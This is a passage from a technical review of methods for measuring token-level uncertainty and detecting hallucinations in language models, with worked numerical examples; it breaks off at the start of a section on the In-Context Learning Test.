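Choosing an even larger model helps with ignorance but may make memorisation worse. It also shifts the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, because a more capable model can predict patterns, such as obscure idioms, that look like free choice when a weaker model is used. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls this division of entropy a "modeling convention" for this kind of reason. Changing the larger model had little practical effect here. A nonlinear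 probe trained on labels from the 30B model scored 0.89 against labels from the 65B model, compared with 0.92 for one trained on the 65B model's labels.

Ahdritz and colleagues tried to avoid using the larger model by writing prompts from Wikidata, a database of facts. A prompt in one direction has a single right answer ("Stockholm is located in"), while the reverse has many ("Sweden is home to"). They did not manage to produce a diverse enough set of prompts, and the models often failed to respond as expected.

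### Why other probes struggle with several right answers

Tomov and colleagues also trained probes on hidden states, but on questions with several right answers their probes did only a little better than chance. Their probes had to predict something different from the probes above, so the two sets of results don't conflict.

Ahdritz and colleagues' probe has to predict whether a prefix allows one continuation or many, which is often clear from the form of the sentence. After "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of", a model can detect that exactly one country fits even if it can't name the country. Detecting this doesn't help on Tomov and colleagues' MAQA* dataset, because every question there has several right answers. Their probe has to predict how far the model's distribution is from a reference distribution, which is based on the right answers and how often Wikipedia mentions each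 one.

Labels based on entropy also miss some gaps in knowledge that the KL divergence would detect. Suppose a prompt asks for a Woolf novel and, for simplicity, each title is one token. The small model splits its probability evenly among four invented titles, and the larger model does the same among four real ones. Both have an entropy of 2 bits, so the label is aleatoric-like, even though the small model gives no probability to any real title. Ahdritz and colleagues also tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence as a target, which compares the two distributions token by token. It would detect this case, but they kept entropy because it was the simplest target that gave high accuracy.

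Ahdritz and colleagues label single positions in running text, where "begin" and "start" are separate outcomes, while Tomov and colleagues compare distributions over meanings. This matters because, according to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a difference in wording can count as epistemic when the outcomes are strings of tokens and as aleatoric when they are meanings. The first study also uses a larger model's confidence as its reference, while the second uses Wikipedia frequencies. The larger model is from the same family as the small model and shares its training data, so its confidence is probably easier to predict from the small model's hidden states than Wikipedia frequencies are.

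Semantic entropy probes predict the spread over meanings, while the classifiers in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) use tokens' hidden states to predict whether a whole response is reliable. A high AUROC on one target is weak evidence of how well a probe would predict another. The AUROC of 0.94 for Ahdritz and colleagues' probe measures agreement with a larger model, not the rate at which marked words are false.

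### Giving more weight to the words that matter

Several methods use only the model that wrote the answer, sometimes with a small helper. The simplest combine its token probabilities into one number. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compares a probe with six such scores, including the highest entropy at any token, the average entropy over the first 20 tokens and the average gap between the two most likely tokens. None of the six accounts for what the tokens mean, so an unusual verb can raise the score as much as a doubtful date.

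*Shifting Attention to Relevance* (2023), known as SAR, weights each token by its relevance. The software removes a token from the answer and measures how much the meaning changes. It then scales these changes to add up to 1. As *CoT-UQ* (2025) writes it out, with R̃ᵢ for the scaled relevance of token zᵢ, the token-level score is

TokenSAR = −Σ R̃ᵢ ln p(zᵢ | earlier tokens)

Suppose a model answers the question about *Mrs Dalloway* with "Published in 1925", and the three words have probabilities of 0.2, 0.95 and 0.6. Without weights, the sum of −ln p is 2.17, and "Published" contributes 74% of it. With relevance weights of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.85, the score is 0.60, and "1925" contributes 73% of it.

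Relevance shows which parts of an answer are important, but not whether the alternatives would have been wrong. Removing "lakes" from "Sweden has beautiful lakes" changes the meaning a great deal, so the word gets a large weight, and its probability of 5% makes the answer look doubtful. The method reduces false alarms from verbs and articles, but not those that arise when the model was free to choose what to mention.

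### Counting only the alternatives that would change the claim

Claim-conditioned probability is calculated from the alternatives a model could have generated at each word. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, divide the uncertainty at each word into three kinds: uncertainty about what sort of claim to make next, such as someone's year of graduation or field of study; about how to phrase the claim; and about its content, such as which year to give. Only the third kind matters for checking facts.

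Their software takes the ten most likely words at a position and puts each in place of the word the model chose. A classifier then compares the new text with the original, using only the part of the claim up to that word. If the new version entails the original, the alternative counts as the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, it counts as a rival answer. If it does neither, the software assumes that the model was considering a different sort of claim and ignores it. The score for a word is

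CCP = Σ p(words that entail) / Σ p(words that entail or contradict)

The original word counts as entailing itself, and function words such as "in" always score 1. A claim's uncertainty is 1 minus the product of its words' scores.

The table gives invented probabilities for "*Mrs Dalloway* appeared in 1925". The question supplies the title, so the model has no uncertainty about it.

| Word | Same meaning | Contradicts | Ignored | CCP |
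|---|---|---|---|---|
| appeared | appeared 0.25, debuted 0.15 | none | follows 0.40, opens 0.20 | 0.40 / 0.40 = 1 |
| 1925 | 1925 0.45 | 1927 0.15, 1924 0.10 | May 0.20, London 0.10 | 0.45 / 0.70 = 0.64 |

The claim's uncertainty is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, all of it from the year. A simpler score, 1 minus the product of the chosen words' probabilities, would be 0.90 if "in" had a probability of 0.9. If the model were certain of the date, the 0.25 probability on the wrong years would move to 1925. The claim-conditioned uncertainty would then drop to 0, but the simpler score would fall only to 0.84.

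The method also separates the two lake sentences. "Finland" scores 0.05 if the other 95% of the probability is on countries that contradict it. "Lakes" scores 1 if the classifier labels "Sweden has beautiful cities" as neither entailing nor contradicting the original.

But wrong guesses can also be compatible with one another. If a model invents four titles to complete "Woolf wrote", the resulting sentences don't contradict each other, because Woolf could have written all four books. Claim-conditioned probability then ignores the three alternatives and reports no uncertainty. It can also report uncertainty where there is none. Given "The founder of Apple is Steve Jobs", a classifier may treat "Steve Wozniak" as a contradiction, so the method counts a correct answer as uncertainty. The method therefore works best for claims whose possible values rule each other out, such as dates, places and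 quantities.

Fadeeva and colleagues tested it on biographies of 100 famous people. FactScore, an automatic checker that consults Wikipedia, judged the English claims. Across four models, the new score predicted unsupported claims with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.71, beating the best rival score for each model by 0.04 to 0.07. On 100 claims checked by hand, it reached 0.78, compared with 0.69 for token entropy and 0.72 for FactScore. In this small sample, the new score identified errors better from the model's own output than FactScore did with access to Wikipedia.

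Comparing single words without the preceding part of the claim lowered the AUROC by 0.02, but giving the classifier the whole sentence so far lowered it by more than 0.07. Using five alternatives instead of ten lowered it by 0.02, which is a drawback with commercial models whose companies reveal only the top few probabilities.

### A faster test for contradiction

Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Token Contradiction*, replace the classifier with word statistics. In their example, a model is completing a price that begins "$1,". If its probability is split between "699" and "499", the uncertainty is about the price, whereas a later split between "an" and "the" affects only the phrasing. They reason that contradictory tokens can usually fill the same positions, so they should have similar neighbours in ordinary text.

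The software looks up each candidate token's most frequent neighbours in Wikipedia, usually three to five. The share of neighbours that two candidates have in common measures how strongly they contradict each other. If "699" and "499" share three of their four most frequent neighbours, their contradiction score is 0.75. A token that is the beginning of another, such as "Max" for "Maximilian", never counts as contradicting it, because the model can still write the rest. The software combines these scores with the candidates' probabilities in a matrix and computes an entropy from its eigenvalues, as in Walha and colleagues' spectral method. This entropy is high only if the probabilities are spread out and the candidates contradict one another.

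The tests covered 16 models, including Llama 3 and Gemma 3, and 9,359 claims in English, French, German and Spanish. Claim-conditioned probability had the best overall AUROC. But at the strictest settings, where a system flags at most a fifth of the false claims, 78% of the new method's flags were right on average, compared with 69% for claim-conditioned probability.

It was also much faster. Without a graphics processor, it added 5.6% to the time needed to generate the text. Dentan and colleagues found that comparable versions of claim-conditioned probability added 46% with a graphics processor and up to 369% without one. Fadeeva and colleagues had measured only 8% in their own tests, so the added time evidently depends a lot on the set-up.

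The contradiction scores contribute less than the method's name suggests. In one comparison, the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when a method finds more errors with fewer false alarms, was 0.452 with the probabilities alone and 0.476 with the contradiction scores added. The scores also don't depend on the rest of the sentence. "Sweden" and "Norway" get the same contradiction score after "Vänern is the largest lake in", where only one can be right, as after "Nordic countries such as", where either would be true. The classifier in the older method can take the preceding words into account.

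### Reading evidence from the raw scores

The softmax turns a model's raw scores, or logits, into probabilities and discards their overall level. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this level reveals how much the model has learned. The paper imagines one model that saw a question three times in training, with a different answer each time, and another that saw it 3,000 times with the same three answers. Both may give each answer a probability of one third, but the second should have higher logits.

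Their method, LogTokU, takes the K highest logits, written α₁ to α_K with sum α₀, and treats them as amounts of evidence. They become the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of probabilities. Two scores follow, where ψ is the digamma function, a standard function close to the logarithm for large values:

AU = −Σ (αₖ / α₀) [ψ(αₖ + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1)]

EU = K / Σ (αₖ + 1)

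Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is the expected entropy. Epistemic uncertainty (EU) falls as the total evidence rises. Together they give four cases, which Ma and colleagues illustrate with a Llama 2 chat model's answer about diabetes.

| | Little evidence (high EU) | Much evidence (low EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Spread out (high AU) | No idea: the model recommends the metal chromium | Several suitable tokens: a comma |
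| Concentrated (low AU) | A suggestion without much knowledge: the model repeats a drug name from earlier in the answer | One clear continuation: "has been" |

If this works, it would distinguish a model that knows many presidents from one that is guessing, in a single pass and without a second model. But adding the same number to every logit changes EU, the measure of the model's ignorance, without changing anything the model writes. For example, logits of 20 and 18 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Adding 10 to both leaves those probabilities the same, but with K = 2, EU falls by a third, from 0.050 to 0.033.

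Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities stay the same, but argue that training still constrains the level of the logits. They rewrite the usual training loss as a loss from evidence-based learning plus terms that penalise large logits. This does not show that training constrains the level, because the complete loss is the same for both pairs of logits, so the penalty terms must cancel any difference between the pairs in the first term. The level may still carry information because of how networks store what they learn, but that is an empirical question.

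The experiments give the idea some support. In one experiment, a model assigned an emotion to a tweet and then used EU to decide whether to add a second, which gained a point if right and could lose one if wrong. This comes close to testing whether EU detects when there are several right answers. LogTokU beat decisions based on entropy or probability for all six Llama models, by 1.6 to 11.4 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, LogTokU predicted wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.64 to 0.73 for token entropy. But the TruthfulQA test multiplies AU by EU, so it doesn't show that the two scores measure different things.

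Medina, Isufaj and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs*, applied a version of these scores to newer models, including Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. They found that token-level scores miss many answers that are confident but wrong, so they also measure how widely the model's hidden states spread across different directions over the course of an answer. They scale this measure to a value S between 0 and 1 and multiply the token-level score by 1 + S. Across three models and six benchmarks, the combined score matched or beat the other methods that need no labelled data. But the factor can at most double the token-level score, so an error with almost no token-level uncertainty will still score close to zero.

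Companies that sell access to a model often keep its logits private. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) trains an open proxy model to reproduce the closed model's responses and reads the evidence from the proxy's logits. Fadeeva and colleagues had earlier objected to measuring uncertainty with a proxy, because the text may differ from what the proxy itself would have written. Training the proxy to imitate the responses should reduce this problem, but the proxy can imitate an answer without knowing the same facts. It may have learned to write "1925" without having seen any of the training text that made the closed model certain of it.

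## How earlier tokens change the uncertainty of later ones

A token's probability reflects only the uncertainty left after the preceding text. Once an answer opens with "She was born in", a place name almost has to follow, even if the model might have generated "I don't know" after a different opening. An answer can therefore look uncertain at one word and certain at the next, although the model's knowledge has not changed.

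### What each token reveals about the meaning

Let M be the meaning cluster of the finished answer, and W₁ to Wₙ its tokens. Before the model writes anything, the uncertainty about M is the semantic entropy, H(M). Once the answer is complete, no uncertainty is left, because each string belongs to exactly one cluster. The average drops along the way must therefore add up to H(M):

H(M) = Σ [ H(M | W₁ … Wₜ₋₁) − H(M | W₁ … Wₜ) ] = Σ I(M; Wₜ | W₁ … Wₜ₋₁)

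The term for token t is the mutual information between the token and the answer's meaning, given the prefix. It measures how much the token reveals about that meaning on average. It is zero for a purely stylistic token and high for a committing token, after which the factual content is largely fixed. The rest of the token's entropy comes from wording. Summing each part over all the tokens gives the same split into meaning and wording as for whole answers.

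Suppose someone asks a language model where a little-known novelist was born. The model opens with "She was born in" (probability 0.5), "Her birthplace is" (0.3) or "I am not sure" (0.2). After either of the first two openings, it names York (0.40), Leeds (0.35) or Hull (0.25). This gives seven possible strings but four meanings: York (0.32), Leeds (0.28), Hull (0.20) and declining to answer (0.20).

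| Part of the answer | Total entropy (nats) | Meaning | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 1.03 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| City | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Whole answer | 1.89 | 1.36 | 0.53 |

About half of the opening's entropy comes from the choice between answering and declining, which affects the meaning. The rest comes from the choice between "She was born in" and "Her birthplace is", which is unrelated to the answer because the city probabilities are the same after both. The city has an entropy of 1.08 nats when the model answers, but the model answers only 80% of the time, so the city contributes 0.86 nats to the total.

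Once the model has written "She was born in", the 0.2 on declining is gone and the probability of York rises from 0.32 to 0.40. The model has learned nothing about the novelist. The probability of a meaning m before a token is always the average of its probabilities after each token w that could come next:

p(m | prefix) = Σ p(w | prefix) × p(m | prefix, w)

For York, this is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.32. York's probability rises to 0.40 after the committed openings and falls to 0 after "I am not sure", and these changes cancel out in the weighted average. Growing confidence over the course of an answer is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the answer is right.

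Uncertainty about the meaning falls on average as an answer is generated, but it can rise in a particular answer. Suppose a model, asked when a novel was published, begins with "It came out in" 90% of the time and always continues with 1925. The other 10% of the time, it begins with "I think it came out in" and continues with 1925 or 1927 with equal probability. The semantic entropy is 0.20 nats at the start and 0.69 nats after "I think". Those two words help predict the year, even though they look like a difference in style.

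### Connectives that steer the answer

"I think" is an example of what Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, call leakage, in which the choice of a connective affects the content that follows. They studied step-by-step reasoning, where models often write words such as "wait" and "thus". They divide the vocabulary into connectives and formatting, which they call scaffolding, and everything else, which they call content. If s is the total probability of the scaffolding tokens, the entropy of the next token is

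H = H(s) + s × H(scaffolding) + (1 − s) × H(content)

H(s) is the uncertainty about whether a scaffolding token comes next. The other terms are the uncertainty about which scaffolding token or which content token it will be. The split is exact however the vocabulary is divided into scaffolding and content tokens.

In a constructed example, one position has a content entropy of only 0.08 nats and another has 1.34, yet the first has the higher total entropy because the model could begin with any of several connectives. In models trained heavily on mathematics or on another model's reasoning, scaffolding such as connectives accounted for 26% to 41% of the highest-entropy fifth of positions. A tool that flagged high-entropy tokens as signs of doubt would often flag connectives.

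Ignoring connectives would also be a mistake. Papamichalis and Ruane prove that the diversity of the final answers can exceed what the content entropies allow only if connectives influence later content or the content tokens leave part of the answer undetermined. They cannot yet measure the whole influence, but in one reasoning model they found 0.81 nats of mutual information between a connective and the first content token after it. This rules out treating connectives as inert, but it doesn't show that they change the final answer, because "wait" and "so" may introduce the same point in different words.

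### Finding the committing token

The highest-entropy token is a poor guide to where a model commits to an answer. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) collected 500 full-sentence answers from a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and located the step at which the model gave each answer. Entropy peaked at that step on average, but the highest-entropy token fell exactly on it in only 20% of individual answers, and within one token of it in 32%.

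They also added up the probability of every token that could begin a correct answer. This total best predicted whether the answer was right when measured at the committing token, and was no better than chance two or more tokens earlier or a few tokens later. The probability of the token the model chose was weakly informative throughout, with AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.62. The total requires a list of right answers, so it can't serve as a detector, but it shows that a measurement can lose its predictive value within a few tokens of the committing one.

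Variation in wording can even change which answer the model gives. In one example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gives "Saint" a probability of 0.24, "C" 0.13 and "St" 0.12, and the tokens that fit the right answer total 0.50. But greedy decoding picks "Mos", the start of "Moscow", because it is the most likely single token, at 0.31. Grouping the first tokens by meaning before choosing would have favoured the right answer.

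Yeom and colleagues report that in 16% to 47% of wrong short answers from instruction-trained models, the tokens that fit the right answer had a total probability of at least 0.2. They conclude that the models often had the right answer available. This conclusion is too strong for most of these cases, because in about 80% of them the model chose a token that fit the right answer but then continued differently, for example with "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The high probability of "Adam" may have come from "Adam Levine", and Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate the two. The cases where the model chose a different first token, as with the cathedral, made up 3% to 10% of wrong answers.

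The "Adam" cases also show that the committing token is not always the first token of a name. A measurement of uncertainty at a fixed place, such as the first token of the answer, will sometimes come before the committing token.

### Resampling from every token

A more direct way to find the committing token is to restart the model from each position and see how the final answers change. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this with GPT-3.5:

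1. Generate one answer, called the base path, and record the likely tokens at each position.
2. At each position, take up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5%. Put each one after the preceding text and generate 30 completions.
3. Have a second model extract the final answer from every completion.
4. Combine the final answers into an outcome distribution for that position, giving more weight to likelier tokens and completions.

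The outcome distribution estimates the probability of each meaning given the prefix, so a sharp change in it marks a token that reveals a lot about the meaning. Bigelow and colleagues call such a token a forking token. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) uses the term differently, for any token with high entropy. That can include a choice between two synonyms that doesn't change the outcome distribution.

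One question required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome over the first part of the base path. At token 34, the model wrote "Mia", and the distribution collapsed onto Mia Sara, who was born on June 19 of a different year. The model then also falsely stated that Mia Sara appeared in the film the question was about. A measurement at the first token would have given a confidence of about 40%, and one at the last token nearly 100%.

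Forks can also occur at punctuation. In a mathematics problem whose correct answer was 21, the model's most likely final answer was $3,528 if it opened a parenthesis at one point and $504 if it chose another token there. A method that checked only names, dates and numbers would have missed this fork.

Forks were common on some tasks and rare on others. A statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 63% of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43% of answers to general-knowledge exam questions, and 32% of answers to questions that combine several facts. It found such changes in 7% of short stories and in none of the answers to a coin-flip puzzle.

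Bigelow and colleagues also estimated how often a sampled answer would finish without drawing a token that greatly changed the outcome distribution. The average was between 0.13 and 0.33, depending on the task. These figures may overstate the instability, because the method weights completions by their probability even though likely ones already appear more often in the samples, so a single completion can dominate the thirty sampled.

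A fork shows that the choice of token affects the meaning, but it doesn't show whether any of the alternatives are wrong. For example, a story could begin in a hotel or on a spaceship, and the choice would affect the rest of the story, but neither opening would be a mistake.

The full analysis uses about a million tokens per answer. A smaller version restarts the model from only a few prefixes, such as the empty answer and the text just before and after each name or date. If answers sampled from just before a phrase vary and those sampled from just after it agree, the answer became fixed somewhere within that phrase. With few samples per prefix, a small difference between two prefixes may be due to chance.

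The choice of prefix also determines which alternatives can still appear. In the birthplace example, resampling after "She was born in" produces all three cities but almost never an admission of ignorance. This affects Ahdritz and colleagues' idea of rewinding when a detector finds missing knowledge. If the software rewinds only to just before the city, the model guesses again, with at most a 40% chance of any one city. Rewinding to the beginning would at least allow the model to decline.

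### Why the rest of the sentence looks certain

After the model writes "York", the rest of the sentence may be easy to predict. The continuation "a city with a famous minster" can have near-zero entropy and be true of York, even if the novelist was born in Leeds. Its low entropy reflects what the model has learned about York and English grammar.

Averaging over tokens makes this worse because, as *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) points out, every position counts equally. In "She was born in York", the entropies are 1.03 nats for the choice of "She", 1.08 for the city and nearly zero for the other three tokens, so the average is 0.42. Adding eight predictable tokens about York lowers the average to 0.16 without making the birthplace any more likely to be right.

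Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, measured the effect on answers from three Llama 2 chat models and Mistral 7B. Annotators had marked as a hallucination every passage that was false or unsupported by the source documents. Entropy distinguished the first token of a hallucination from ordinary tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8. For later tokens in the same passage, the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5. The typical marked passage was six to eight tokens long, so entropy barely distinguished most of its tokens from ordinary ones. Even the first token was much easier to detect in some answers than in others.

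Newer models have a similar problem in long answers. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested more than 50 models on tasks with a single correct output, such as multiplying matrices, so they could check each number or word without another model's judgement. Within a single answer, confidence scores ranked correct numbers or words above incorrect ones with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.7 for many models. The scores worked better for whole lines.

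### Errors that lead to more errors

After a model names the wrong city, the predictable text that follows may add no new errors. But sometimes the model invents support for what it has already written. Zhang, Press and colleagues named this effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) and studied it in the versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 available at the time.

The test had 500 yes-or-no questions for each of three tasks: whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before doing any of the work the question required. The first token was often wrong, and the rest of the answer then gave a justification for it. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime because it was 13 × 745, but that product is 9685.

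Zhang and colleagues then gave each model the false claims from its own explanations in a new session. ChatGPT identified 67% of them as false and GPT-4 identified 87%. For example, GPT-4 had named John P. Hale as a senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania, but when asked separately, it correctly answered that Hale went to Bowdoin. Many of these errors therefore came from the prefix rather than from missing knowledge. However, the percentages cover only false claims, so they don't show how often the models would have rejected true ones.

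Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 did not help. Asking the models to think step by step before answering greatly improved accuracy, because they no longer had to commit to an answer at the first token. But an early mistake in the steps could still lead to later ones, as it did in about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers.

These results are from 2023, and the models are long out of date. More recent work has tested whether earlier errors cause later ones or both have a common cause, such as a hard topic. Amit and colleagues had a model rewrite a DNA sequence, swapping A with T and C with G, a task in which one wrong letter doesn't change what the next should be. They then corrupted right letters or fixed wrong ones in what the model had already written, and had it write the next letter again.

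Corrupting earlier letters made the next one less likely to be right, and correcting them made it more likely, though corruption had the larger effect. The accuracy of the whole prefix mattered about twice as much as that of the last ten letters. Length also reduced accuracy, but 95% of that effect had occurred by about the 67th letter. Because the prompt stayed the same, these results are good evidence that errors in the prefix cause further errors. However, a model may partly be treating the corrupted letters as examples of what the user wants, and it is unclear whether the effects would be similar in size for factual prose.

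In the observational results across all the tasks, when 15% of the earlier units were wrong, later ones were right only about half the time. These results are less reliable because the scoring compares units by position. If a model leaves out one number, every later number may count as wrong even if the model calculated it correctly.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared Qwen3 models with a larger model from the same family on factual prose. After the first unsupported claim in an answer, the smaller model's entropy halved within one token, while its disagreement with the larger model took three to five tokens to halve. Comparison with an outside reference could therefore still reveal a problem when the smaller model's own uncertainty had mostly disappeared.

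For the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. Chakrabarti concludes that larger models snowball faster. The ratio rises mainly because larger models make fewer errors after a supported claim (29% for the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 74% for the smallest). Multiplying these rates by the ratios gives error rates after an unsupported claim of about 50% and 80%, so the larger model was more accurate in both cases. The comparison also can't fully rule out that some parts of an answer are harder than others, although the ratio stayed above 1 in answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims.

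Chakrabarti also used the larger model to adjust the smaller model's token probabilities after an error, which reduced later unsupported claims by 35% to 74% across six models from three families. The adjustment kept the average disagreement between the two models constant, to show that variation in their disagreement caused the errors. But it still used the larger model to evaluate every candidate token, so some of the improvement may have come from the larger model's knowledge.

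Semantic entropy was also less sensitive to follow-on errors. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it averaged 0.26 nats for the first unsupported claim in a run and 0.17 for the unsupported claims that came directly after it. Across the four models tested, there were almost four times as many follow-on claims as first claims.

### Checking claims in a fresh context

One practical check, based on Zhang and colleagues' second session, is to extract a claim, rewrite it to make sense on its own, and ask the model about it without showing its earlier answer. Farquhar and colleagues' biography procedure does only part of this because it leaves the preceding text in the prompt, and an error in that text can still influence the new answers.

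Removing the earlier text can also remove context the claim depends on. "She moved there in 1931" is impossible to check without knowing who moved and where. If the model was answering from a document, the check should keep the document and leave out only the model's own writing. A fresh session doesn't give the model new knowledge, so it may make the same guess again.

The check works best early, before other text builds on the claim. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studied a chain of four language-model stages, each rewriting the previous one's output. GPT-4o's error detection rate was 21 percentage points lower at the last stage than at the first, because raw facts had become part of a narrative and were harder to check. Using the same tools between stages instead of only at the end reduced the share of surviving errors by 42 percentage points. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*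 (2026) found that in research systems from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that later errors depended on occurred in the early stage.

### Lowering randomness as a sentence proceeds

Another approach changes how the software samples. In nucleus sampling, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold p, often 0.9, and draws only from those. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, reasoned that randomness is mostly harmless at the start of a sentence, when almost anything could follow, and more likely to cause a factual error near the end. Their factual-nucleus sampling lowers the threshold with each token and resets it at the start of every sentence. For the t-th token,

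pₜ = max(ω, p × λᵗ⁻¹)

λ sets how fast the threshold falls, and ω is the lowest value it can reach. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the threshold is 0.9 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.3 from the twelfth on. In "She was born in York", the city is the fifth token. York and Leeds together have a probability of 0.75, which is enough to pass 0.59, so Hull drops out. If the city came tenth, the threshold would be 0.35 and only York would remain.

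Lee and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The table gives the share of named entities that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article, the share of distinct four-word sequences across ten continuations, and how often the text got stuck repeating.

| Decoding | Name errors | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
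| Factual-nucleus, ω = 0.7 | 46.2% | 0.78 | 1.2% |
| Factual-nucleus, ω = 0.3 | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |

With ω = 0.3, the method made almost as few name errors as greedy decoding and produced far more varied text. It also made fewer errors than nucleus sampling with a lower fixed threshold at the same level of diversity.

The method can't supply a missing fact. Greedy decoding has no randomness, yet a 530-billion-parameter model using it still had a name error rate of 21%, and in one case credited a Nicholas Sparks novel to another writer of similar books. Lowering the threshold also hides evidence that the model lacks the fact. If only York remains, every sample that names a city will name York, and anyone comparing the samples will see agreement. Uncertainty should therefore be measured on the original probabilities, before the software discards any tokens.

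Position in the sentence is also only a rough guide to where facts occur. "In 1925, Woolf published" has a date near the beginning, where the threshold is still high, while "One component of the fire triangle is" has a free choice near the end. *REAL Sampling* (2024) instead sets the threshold separately for each token, using an estimate of how much entropy an infinitely large model would have at that point. This is similar to Ahdritz and colleagues' use of a larger model as a reference. The method depends on a good estimate, but it should allow variety late in a sentence when many continuations are acceptable.

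### When later tokens correct an early slip

All these methods can go wrong when a model corrects itself. Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 occasionally admit an initial mistake and revise its answer. In such cases, the model was not committed to its first answer, so the text after it is worth measuring.

Suppose York is the right answer, and whenever the model names Leeds or Hull, there is a 30% chance that it continues with ", or rather York". The final answer is then York 46% of the time instead of 32%. The semantic entropy is 1.27 nats. The opening resolves 0.50 of this, the city 0.48, and the correction or its absence 0.29. A detector that stopped at the first city would miss the last 0.29 nats, and might flag "Leeds" in an answer that goes on to correct it.

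Factual-nucleus sampling would prevent the correction within the sentence. The threshold for the sixth token is 0.53, so if a full stop has a probability of 0.7 after "Leeds", the full stop is the only token left. Ordinary nucleus sampling at 0.9 would keep both the full stop and the correction. The model could still make the correction in a new sentence, because the threshold resets to 0.9 there.

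Resampling can show whether a model has settled on an answer. If completions that start after "Leeds" sometimes end with York, it has not, and the software should score the final claim instead. A fresh-context check should likewise use the corrected claim, not the one it replaced. A correction may not undo all of the error's effects, though, because the wrong city stays in the model's prefix. When Amit and colleagues fixed earlier errors, by contrast, they replaced the wrong letters.

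## Showing the model an answer and measuring how far it moves

Earlier text in the prompt changes what a model writes next. This makes uncertainty harder to measure late in an answer, but researchers can also use the effect. Someone who doesn't know where Vänern is learns something from hearing "Sweden", but someone who already knows the range of things people say about Sweden learns nothing from hearing one more of them. Several methods therefore show a model an answer to a question and measure how much its next answer to the same question changes.

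### Two labels for the same X-ray

The reasoning is easiest to follow with two outcomes. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, imagine a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. The model gives each scan in a group a probability of 50%. Every scan may be ambiguous, so that any doctor is equally likely to say yes or no. Or half the scans may show bones that clearly need a cast and half bones that clearly don't, and the model can't tell them apart.

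If one doctor labels each scan, half the labels are 1 (cast) and half are 0 (no cast) in both situations. We can tell the situations apart if a second doctor independently labels each scan too.

| Labels from two doctors | Every scan is ambiguous | Every scan has a clear answer that the model lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 25% | 50% |
| 01 | 25% | 0 |
| 10 | 25% | 0 |
| 11 | 25% | 50% |

Before anyone sees a label, the uncertainty about the second doctor's label is 0.69 nats in both columns. Seeing the first doctor's label leaves it at 0.69 when the scans are ambiguous and reduces it to 0 when they are clear.

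Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, use such pairs to test whether a predictor represents its own ignorance. Their example is a drawing that people might label a rabbit or a duck. They ask for a joint prediction, which gives a probability to each pair of labels, and score it by −ln of the probability of the pair that occurs, so lower scores are better. Suppose two people always agree about the drawing. A network that just multiplies its single predictions of 50% gives each pair 25% and scores 1.39 nats. A network that gives 50% each to "rabbit, rabbit" and "duck, duck" scores 0.69. On single labels, both networks score 0.69. The paper proves that a predictor can do well on single labels and still lead to decisions no better than random guesses, and that good joint predictions lead to nearly optimal decisions.

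Many cases lie between these extremes, such as the forecaster who can't tell the 90% coin from the 10% coin. After one head, the coin is probably the one that lands heads 90% of the time, so the chance of a second head rises from 0.5 to 0.82. For a coin known to be fair, it stays at 0.5. The distribution p over single answers doesn't contain the probability of a second answer given the first. These methods use that probability, so the proof that no score computed from p alone can measure ignorance doesn't apply to them.

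### The In-Context Learning Test

In the study that introduced the lake sentences, Ahdritz and colleagues applied this idea to ordinary language models with no extra training. Their In-Context Learning Test uses the model's own guesses as hints:

1. Give the model a prompt, such as "Vänern is the largest lake in", and note its most likely next tokens.
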